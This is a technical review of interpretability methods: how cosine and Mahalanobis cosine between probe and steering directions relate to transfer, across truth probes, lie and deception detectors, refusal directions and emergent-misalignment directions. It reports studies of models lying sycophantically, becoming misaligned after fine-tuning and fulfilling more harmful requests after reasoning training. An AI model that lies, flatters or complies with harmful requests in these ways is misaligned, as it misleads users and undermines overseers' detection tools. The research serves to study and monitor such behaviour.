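This explains why different researchers found both good and bad transfer. But the directions at either end may not represent truth. The specific ones could reflect quirks in how a language model wrote the false statements, a limitation Ying and colleagues acknowledge. The general one could be a sum of separate directions, each useful for a different dataset, as in the experiment by Azizian and colleagues. So even if one direction classifies every dataset, the model may not have a single concept of truth.

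Steering gives some support for the idea of a sum. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B while it answered 1,024 factual questions, and measured the log odds of the correct answer against a wrong answer of the same kind, such as another person's name. Specific directions raised the log odds by 0.05 on average and the general direction lowered them by 0.07, which multiplies the odds by only about 1.05 and 0.93. The test also favours directions learned from factual statements, and the specific direction for sycophancy lowered the log odds even more than the general one did.

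Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with their base versions. Probes trained on four of the truth types (all except ethical) had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. This drop doesn't depend on which cosine they used, because AUROC isn't calculated from cosines between probes. In the Qwen models, the cosines between truth and sycophancy probes fell only when they used stronger regularisation, which limits the size of a probe's weights. They suggest that this shift between base and chat models may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, though the link is only a correlation.

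### Why the Mahalanobis cosine predicts transfer

The June paper by Ying and colleagues proves why the relationship is so close to a straight line. Take a target dataset with two equally large classes, such as true and false statements. Let δ be the difference between the class means and Σ_in the covariance within the classes. A probe w, trained on some other dataset, scores each hidden state by its inner product with w. Its signal-to-noise ratio on the target data is

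s = (w · δ) / √(wᵀ Σ_in w)

This is the gap between the average scores of the two classes, measured in standard deviations within a class.

The next step turns s into an AUROC. Draw one true and one false statement at random, and subtract the false one's score from the true one's. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution, this difference is normal too. Its mean is s standard deviations and its variance is twice that of a single score, so the probability that it is positive is

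AUROC = Φ(s / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The reference for the cosine is the best possible probe for the target data, w* = Σ_in⁻¹ δ. Its signal-to-noise ratio, z, is the highest any probe can reach. The full covariance of the target data is Σ = Σ_in + ¼δδᵀ. If we rescale w so that its scores have a standard deviation of 1 within the classes, the three products in the Mahalanobis cosine are

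wᵀΣw* = s(1 + z²/4), wᵀΣw = 1 + s²/4, and w*ᵀΣw* = z²(1 + z²/4)

Dividing the first by the square roots of the other two gives

cos_M(w, w*) = (s / z) √((1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4))

When z is large, this is close to s / √(4 + s²), which depends only on s.

Both the AUROC and the cosine are now S-shaped functions of s. They rise steeply around zero and flatten as s grows, so most of the bending cancels when we plot one against the other. The slope at the centre is 1/√π, or 0.564. For example, a probe with s = 2 has an AUROC of Φ(1.41) = 0.92 and a Mahalanobis cosine of 2/√8 = 0.71. A straight line through the centre predicts 0.5 + 0.564 × 0.71 = 0.90, which is close. Other values of s give:

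| Signal-to-noise ratio, s | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC | Straight-line prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.82 | −0.38 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.998 | 1.00 |

By this formula, the AUROC of 0.28 for the expectation-inverted probe corresponds to a Mahalanobis cosine of about −0.38, and the AUROC of 0.55 for sycophantic lying corresponds to about 0.09.

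### When the prediction fails

The proof assumes that the reference is the best probe for the target data. Logistic regression comes close enough, but a difference of means ignores the covariance within the classes. When Ying and colleagues used differences of means on the truthfulness data, R² fell to 0.79. The straight line is therefore less reliable for directions like those of Armstrong and colleagues.

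Using the within-class covariance instead of the full covariance lowered R² to 0.83. The cosine is then exactly s/z, which has no S-shape to cancel the bend in the AUROC.

The classes must also be far apart. When z is small, the slope depends on z, so each dataset has its own line. In simulated data with z between 0.1 and 2, each dataset's line fitted well, but a single line through all the points had an R² of only 0.67.

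Unequal classes change the slope too, because the factor of ¼ in the covariance becomes π(1 − π), where π is the share of one class. R² fell to 0.84 in simulations where this share ranged from 50% down to 0.4%. This could matter for monitoring, where lies may be rare. For example, a probe with s = 2 on data with z = 20 has a Mahalanobis cosine of 0.71 when the classes are equal. If only 1% of the examples are lies, the cosine is 0.22, although the AUROC is still 0.92. A researcher who applied the balanced-class line to that cosine would expect an AUROC of about 0.62.

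### How much of the fit follows from the definition

The Mahalanobis cosine between two probes equals the correlation between their scores. If the target's own probe separates its classes almost perfectly, its scores nearly match the labels. The cosine is then close to the correlation between the other probe's scores and the labels, which for classes of equal size is exactly s / √(4 + s²), the formula for large z. AUROC also measures how well a probe's scores agree with the labels, so the cosine and AUROC are almost certain to rise together.

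Ying and colleagues report that z was above 20 for every dataset, and between 88 and 478 in the main test. Values that high probably reflect overfitting, because a probe can fit nearly any labels when each dataset has at most a few thousand training examples in 8,192 dimensions. The Mahalanobis cosine therefore in effect measures how well the first probe does on one half of the target data, and this predicts how well it does on the other half. If so, an R² of 0.98 is much less surprising.

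*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the Mahalanobis cosine against plain cosine, using probes trained on Llama-3.3-70B with datasets from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that models produced themselves. The results supported the Mahalanobis cosine, which explained 82% of the variance in how well the probes transferred, compared with 19% for plain cosine. But simply correlating each probe's scores with the labels explained 93%.

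They also ran a preregistered test with a different kind of direction, the average hidden state when a model role-plays deceptive characters minus the average when it role-plays honest ones. They built one direction from each of ten families of questions. The Mahalanobis cosine explained 67% of the variance in how well these directions transferred, compared with 41% for plain cosine, so the correction still helped but left a third of the variance unexplained.

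The measure also needs labelled target data, both to train the reference probe and to estimate the covariance. A researcher who has those labels can compute the AUROC directly, so the Mahalanobis cosine is more useful for describing how two probes relate than for predicting whether a probe will detect a new kind of lie. Even then, the same two probes can have different Mahalanobis cosines on definitional statements and sycophantic answers.

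### Similar scores without a shared mechanism

Two probes can agree on a dataset because they detect different things that happen to occur together in it. Al Zami and colleagues found a clear case in a Liars' Bench dataset in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. One of their role-play directions, which contrasts characters who pretend not to know something with honest ones, separated lies from honest replies with an AUROC of 0.92. Checking only whether the reply denied knowledge also gave 0.92, because nearly all the lies were denials and most honest replies were not.

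At the benchmark's threshold, the direction flagged 88% of the lies but also 95% of the honest denials. Among replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", the direction's AUROC fell to 0.71, within the range of random directions. On the full dataset, the direction would look closely related to a lie probe even though it mostly detects the wording.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found a similar problem in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. On statements with "not", its AUROC was close to zero in layers 4 to 10, meaning it scored the false statement above the true one in almost every pair. In the middle layers, it worked on both kinds. An early-layer comparison that used only statements without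 "not" could make this probe look like a general truth probe.

Poulis and colleagues also found that probes for arithmetic and for counting how many cities in a list are in a given country became accurate only in later layers. Whether a model seems to have one truth direction therefore depends partly on the layer and the task. Poulis and colleagues still compare probes by plain cosine, but the AUROC differences don't depend on it.

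Some evidence still supports the view that there are several directions. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained deception probes on Gemma-2-9B with different pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, and tested them on ten datasets. The standard pair gave an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative gave 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset, from those written for particular types of deception, gave 0.797, but this figure is too optimistic because they chose the best pairs after seeing the results. They conclude that developers should match probes to the kinds of deception that concern them. That is sensible advice for probes trained on a narrow set of examples, but broader training might still find a shared direction.

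### Variance, length and frequency

All the evidence for the Mahalanobis cosine concerns unequal variance in hidden states. None of these experiments varies token frequency or matches it between true and false statements, so they do not isolate its effect. Frequency could contribute to the variance, and it could also give a probe a shortcut if false statements contain rarer words. To test for this shortcut, researchers could use each name equally often in true and false statements and check whether the probe still works.

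Vector length may have a more direct link to truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) studies a one-layer model trained on artificial sequences in which two subjects are each followed by an attribute. The attributes are either both correct or both random. After a correct first pair, parts of the hidden state cancel, which makes it shorter. Layer normalisation then scales it up more than it would a longer one, and the model predicts the second attribute with more confidence. The subjects are all equally common, so differences in their frequency cannot explain the effect. It is still an open question whether large models separate true from false statements in this way.

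## Comparing refusal, misalignment and steering directions

Researchers can test truthfulness probes on new data, but claims about refusal and misalignment directions are often based on the cosine similarity itself, usually between two differences of means. A difference of means contains every average difference between its two classes, including those unrelated to the concept.

Suppose each hidden state is roughly

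h = μ + t c + g f + noise

Here μ is the shared offset, c is the concept's direction, and t is 1 for texts that show the concept and 0 for the others. The number g measures some other property of the text, such as its format, length or average word frequency, and f is the direction in which that property moves hidden states. Subtracting the average of one class from the average of the other gives

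v = c + (ḡ₁ − ḡ₀) f + noise

The offset cancels. The term with f, a nuisance component, cancels only if the property has the same average in both classes.

Suppose harmful requests use rarer words than harmless ones, bad advice uses rarer words than good advice, and each difference in word frequency adds 3 along the same frequency direction. If the two concept vectors are perpendicular and have length 4, the refusal direction is (4, 0, 3) and the misalignment direction is (0, 4, 3). Their cosine is 9/25, or 0.36, even though the concepts are unrelated. If bad advice used more common words than good advice by the same margin, the cosine would be −0.36.

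In real datasets, the two classes of prompts can differ a lot in wording. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), a classifier given only which words each prompt contained separated the classes with an AUROC of 0.993, both for refusal and for evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that someone is testing it). Some of the words that distinguish the classes are part of the concept, since a harmful request usually names a harm, but others may not be.

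The influence of word frequency also depends on which tokens researchers read. If they read the hidden state at a fixed token of the chat format, that token's frequency is the same in every prompt, and the frequency of other words can affect the hidden state only through attention. Averaging hidden states over all the words in a text makes the result depend directly on how frequent those words are.

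Removing the component that two directions share is a risky correction, because steering may depend on that component. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) built directions for four emotions in a speech model, three of which had cosines of 0.89 to 0.94 with a common direction. Removing that common component changed the cosine between the angry and happy directions from 0.69 to −0.56, but steering with what remained of the angry direction no longer made the speech sound angry. Arithmetic also explains most of the negative cosine, because the removal leaves three vectors that nearly add up to zero, and three equally long vectors that add up to zero have an average pairwise cosine of −0.5.

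### A wider chance level

The usual chance level for a cosine, 1/√d, assumes that random directions are equally likely to point anywhere. If they follow the covariance of the hidden states instead, the standard deviation is about

1/√d_eff, with d_eff = (Σ_j λ_j)² / Σ_j λ_j²

where λ_j is the variance along principal component j. With equal variance everywhere, the effective dimension d_eff equals d. With the variance spread evenly over 100 directions it is 100, and random cosines have a standard deviation of 0.1. In a model with a width of 8,192, a cosine of 0.15 would then be 1.5 standard deviations above zero, while the usual calculation gives about 14.

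This wider level is right for sampling noise, because the difference between the averages of two random groups has a covariance proportional to that of the hidden states. Real concept directions need not follow that covariance. Acharya and colleagues found that they lean towards low-variance directions in most models, so the wider level may sometimes be too strict. The level also depends on the texts, since hidden states from a narrow set of prompts can have far fewer effective dimensions than those from general text.

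### What the controls can detect

Shuffling the labels measures this chance level directly. Researchers randomly reassign the class labels within each dataset, recompute both directions and take their cosine, and repeat this many times. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) distinguishes this control from random vectors that have the same covariance as the activations. The random vectors test whether any typical direction would give the result, while shuffled labels test whether the fitting procedure alone would. The shuffled-label control can be hard to pass. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, the signal exceeded the shuffled-label level by two standard deviations in only 3 of 11 combinations of model and concept.

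Split-half reliability, the cosine between versions of a direction computed from two halves of the examples, measures the effect of noise. For n examples per class, *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) derives the expected value

E[cos] ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/d

where ρ is the distance between the class means, in standard deviations of one coordinate. Wider models and closer classes therefore need more examples. The derivation assumes equal variance in every direction, but the formula fits the figures from Scherbakov and colleagues well. It implies that two batches of m stories a side should agree at m/(m + k) for some constant k. Their typical cosine of about 0.43 with eight stories gives k ≈ 10.6, which predicts 0.92 for 128 stories and 0.98 for 500, close to what they reported.

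Researchers can also use the split-half cosine r_h to correct a comparison for noise. The expected agreement between two samples of the full size is r = 2r_h/(1 + r_h). Dividing the observed cosine between two directions by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are their values of r, gives roughly the cosine without noise. If two directions have a cosine of 0.4 and each has r = 0.5, the corrected cosine is 0.8. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly judges the cosine between two directions against their split-half figures rather than against 1. Topics shared between the halves would inflate the agreement, so *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) keeps every topic within one half.

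Neither shuffling the labels nor comparing split halves detects a nuisance component, such as a difference in prompt format between the two classes. Shuffling mixes both formats into both classes, so the format difference disappears from the shuffled directions but stays in the real one. Both halves of a split contain the same format difference, so a direction that measured only prompt length could still have a split-half cosine of 0.99.

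Detecting nuisance components requires prompts that match in format, length and average log word frequency. If matching is impossible, researchers can build a frequency direction from harmless prompts alone, by subtracting activations for prompts with common words from activations for prompts with rare words, and check its cosine with each concept direction. Matching is still preferable when possible. For text length, Liu and Shu found that removing directions afterwards worked less well than dealing with length itself. The comparisons below do not match word frequency between classes, so they cannot isolate its effect.

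### Refusal, harmfulness and persona directions

A model may represent the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal. Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.16 between the directions for harmfulness and refusal in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, and called them nearly orthogonal. A cosine of 0.16 is far above the usual chance level. But it would be well within chance if the model's hidden states were as concentrated as those of OLMo-3, where the 95th percentile for random cosines was 0.41. The harmfulness direction also came from the instruction and the refusal direction from a later token, which could lower the cosine even if the concepts were closely related. The harmfulness direction separated harmful from harmless requests by five standard deviations, which is better evidence that the model encodes harmfulness.

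In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 refusal directions in Gemma-2-9B, for categories ranging from hate speech to requests too incomplete to answer. For each direction, they used 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 benign ones. They call the directions geometrically distinct because the cosine similarities between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6.

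Noise does not explain these values, since directions from different samples of the same category had average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99. Overlap between samples could raise these cosines, since the hate speech set has only about 50 prompts and any two samples of 32 share at least 14. But the crime category, with well over 100 prompts, also reached 0.99.

A bigger problem is that ten of the eleven directions subtract an average of benign prompts from the same pool. Two such directions have a cosine of 0.5 if the two category averages and the benign average are all equally far apart, like the verb differences that both subtract "add". Categories with no special relation would therefore give cosines of about 0.4 to 0.6. The published cosines among these ten directions average 0.59. The eleventh direction has its own benign prompts, and its cosines with the others average 0.38.

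The source of the prompts may also affect the similarity between directions. All ten directions use benign prompts from the WildGuardMix dataset, but only one also takes its contrasting prompts from there. The other nine take theirs from CoCoNot or SorryBench, so they include any difference in style between the datasets. Four CoCoNot categories contain requests that are impossible or unclear rather than dangerous. The directions for these categories have an average cosine of 0.64 with the direction for CoCoNot's safety category, 0.48 with those for the SorryBench categories and 0.24 with the WildGuardMix direction. Differences between the datasets would produce this order, although the harmful requests may also differ in kind.

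Joad and colleagues checked for the influence of topic, not style. They had a language model label the subject of each prompt and found that every category covered many subjects. They also rewrote prompts to invite a different reason for refusing while keeping the topic, rebuilt the direction and steered the model with it. In one of six tests, the number of refusals that gave the intended reason rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. In three others it rose by 4 to 7, and in two it did not rise. They conclude that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing, but only one of the six tests shows this clearly.

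Steering along any of the 11 directions made the model refuse more often, including on benign prompts, and at high strengths the effects were nearly identical. This was true even of the directions for incomplete requests and over-refusal, whose cosine was −0.06. Joad and colleagues note that the effects are easier to tell apart at moderate strengths, where refusal rates are not yet near their maximum. The model's explanations for refusing also differed between directions. Two directions with a near-zero cosine can therefore have related effects on behaviour.

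Persona directions raise the opposite problem, a high cosine with several possible explanations. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.75 between the directions for "calm" and "dependable" and −0.71 between those for "calm" and "careless", and attributes both to cultural stereotypes in the training text. If the directions for "dependable" and "careless" are nearly opposite, the second figure adds little to the first. The 0.75 could also come from a restrained tone shared by the calm and dependable texts. Repeating the comparison with texts matched for tone would help to decide between these explanations.

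### Do misalignment directions converge?

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo and colleagues supported their claim of a single misalignment direction partly with cosine similarities above 0.8. Li and colleagues report that Soligo's team also used the direction to induce and reduce misalignment. This shows that the direction affects behaviour, but the high cosine similarities could still come partly from something else the training sets share.

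Li and colleagues suspected the format. The medical, financial and sports datasets in this research all consist of people asking for advice, while the insecure-code dataset consists of programming tasks. They rewrote datasets from one format to the other without changing the content, trained new models and compared the directions in Qwen2.5-32B:

| Training sets compared | Content | Format | Average cosine |
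|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | Different | Both conversational | 0.80 |
| Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | Same | Different | 0.46 |
| Bad medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | Different | Different | −0.12 |

Changing the format lowered the cosine more than changing the content did. This comparison comes closest here to testing the effect of a nuisance component, although changing the training format can also change what the model learns. The format change also made training less effective, cutting misalignment by about half on average, so the directions from code-trained models may be noisier. However, noise pulls cosines towards zero, so it would not explain why the last pair's cosine was negative at every layer.

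An intervention in an Olmo model supports the same conclusion. Removing the medical model's own misalignment direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model raised them to 15.3%, so the two directions have different effects.

Matching examples more closely removes only some nuisance components. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) contrasts misaligned and aligned answers to the same 50 prompts, which cancels differences between prompts but not between answers. The paper notes that its direction may encode content or style, and uses it to trace the model's computation rather than to measure misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found moderate to high similarity between the shifts that fine-tuning causes on training and evaluation prompts.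 They compared the overlap between the two sets of prompts with baselines from both random vectors and other real activations, which is fairer than using random vectors alone.

### Reasoning against safety

Fine-tuning on harmless maths and coding problems can make a model less safe. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that this fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen2.5-3B fulfilled from 10.0% to 20.3%, and the share for the 7B model from 13.3% to 25.3%. They attribute this to opposed directions for reasoning and safety, so that improving one moves the model away from the other.

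Their safety direction is the average hidden state after a refusal minus the average after the start of a compliant answer, over 520 harmful prompts. Their reasoning direction contrasts correct reference solutions with the model's own incorrect ones. They report only whitened cosines:

| Measurement | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 2,048 | 3,584 |
| Whitened cosine, first layer | +0.47 | +0.26 |
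| Negative in every layer from | 10 | 4 |
| Average over the layers they selected | −0.13 (layers 20–26) | −0.13 (layers 15–19) |
| Most negative value | −0.23 | −0.75 |
| Average displacement along the safety direction, selected layers | −0.013, mixed signs | −7.08, all negative |

Nuisance components could explain some of these cosines. All 520 refusals are the same two sentences, while the compliant answers vary in wording and length. For the 3B model, there are 38 correct and 316 incorrect competition solutions, a total of 354 for a set of 356 problems. This suggests that each problem went into only one class, with the easier ones in the correct class. The 3B model's cosine is larger in the first layer (+0.47) than in any later layer. A hidden state that early mostly reflects the token itself, so the most likely cause is a surface similarity.

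The whitening does not solve this, because Zhu and colleagues estimated the covariance from only 600 hidden states. At least 1,449 directions in the 3B model and 2,985 in the 7B model therefore have an estimated variance of zero. The regulariser of 0.001 gives each of these directions about 1,000 times the weight of a direction with variance 1. Changing the regulariser can even change the sign of a whitened cosine, as the example with (5, 1) and (5, −1) showed. Zhu and colleagues point out that the regularised matrix is numerically stable, which means they could invert it, but the variances it assigns to these directions may still be wrong.

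The sample of 600 hidden states is also poorly matched to the two concept directions, because it comes from the ends of prompts and they come from the ends of responses. Differences between response endings, such as the fixed last words of the refusal, may lie largely in directions that the sample doesn't cover, and whitening would then magnify them. Tens of thousands of hidden states from the ends of varied responses would give a better covariance estimate. Computing plain cosines and trying a few other values of the regulariser would show how much the result depends on the correction.

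The consistently negative sign is weaker evidence than it looks, because each layer's hidden state includes most of the previous one. The negative cosines at 26 layers of the 3B model are therefore far from 26 independent confirmations. Zhu and colleagues also report no shuffled-label or split-half results to show how large the cosines would be by chance.

The displacement measure gives a clearer result, at least in the 7B model. It projects the change that fine-tuning makes to a hidden state onto the safety direction. In the 7B model, the hidden states moved away from refusal at every selected layer. In the 3B model, they moved away at some layers and toward it at others, and the shifts nearly cancelled out. The measure's magnitude grows with the length of the hidden states, and its value reaches about −104 in the last three layers of the 7B model. Dividing by the total size of the change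 would separate direction from length.

Zhu and colleagues also report that prompts with larger shifts away from safety became more harmful, with rank correlations of 0.475 in the 3B model and 0.277 in the 7B model. But they define displacement as negative when a hidden state moves away from refusal, so the correlations should be negative if a rise in harmfulness counts as positive. The positive correlations support their claim only if they subtracted the harmfulness scores so that a rise counts as negative.

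The best evidence that the safety direction matters is that penalising movement along it during fine-tuning brought harmful responses back to 10.0% in the 3B model and 11.3% in the 7B model. The penalty doesn't involve the reasoning direction, so its success doesn't show that reasoning and safety are opposed. The 14B model would be a useful comparison, because it did not become less safe after training on the same kind of data. If its reasoning and safety directions are just as opposed, the cosine between them cannot explain why the smaller models became less safe.

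### Does cosine predict steering success?

In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) compared cosine similarity with steering behaviour in UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, three models that generate both text and images. For each of eight concepts, such as happy versus sad, they built one steering vector from 100 pairs of sentences and another from 100 pairs of edited images. They used each vector to steer both kinds of output, and used a language model to judge whether the result had moved towards the concept.

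Comparing a text vector with an image vector removes many shared nuisance components. Sentence length and word frequency can affect the text vector, but they have no obvious way to affect one built from images. A positive cosine between the two is therefore better evidence of a shared concept than one between two text directions. In UniAR's middle layers, the cosine was 0.60 for colour, 0.47 for emotion and 0.31 for age. Zeng and colleagues put the threshold for chance at 0.03, but also found that UniAR's hidden states are strongly anisotropic. If that left only 100 effective dimensions, the threshold would be 0.2. Colour, emotion and age would still exceed it, but chaos, with a cosine of 0.14, would not.

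To measure transfer, they divided a vector's success in the other medium by the success of the vector built there, a ratio they call recovery. Across all models, cosine had a rank correlation of 0.38 with recovery, but the results varied widely:

| Model | Transfer | Correlation of cosine with recovery | Correlation of cosine with the transferred vector's own success |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAR | Text to image | 0.76 | 0.80 |
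| UniAR | Image to text | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Emu3.5 | Text to image | −0.27 | 0.42 |
| Emu3.5 | Image to text | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Liquid | Text to image | −0.12 | 0.32 |
| Liquid | Image to text | 0.69 | 0.35 |

Three of the six correlations with recovery are significant, but only one remains significant when we use the transferred vector's success alone. In the other two, cosine may partly track how well the comparison vector works. Each correlation also uses only 21 points, from seven concepts at three depths, and these are not all independent.

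The results for Liquid include clear counterexamples. In its middle layers, the text and image vectors for emotion had a cosine of 0.02, yet the text vector steered images slightly better than the image vector did (a recovery of 1.03). For size, the cosine was −0.01 and the recovery was 1.34. Noise cannot explain the cosine for emotion, because the lowest split-half figure for any vector was 0.45, and that much noise would shrink a cosine by less than a quarter.

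A vector can also steer successfully while containing nuisance components. Zeng and colleagues averaged a text vector with a random direction of the same length, which reduced its expected cosine with the original to 0.71. The average steering score on text fell only from 0.56 to 0.50. A steering test could therefore miss a nuisance component as long as the concept itself, despite that component contributing 0.5 to the cosine between any two directions that share it.
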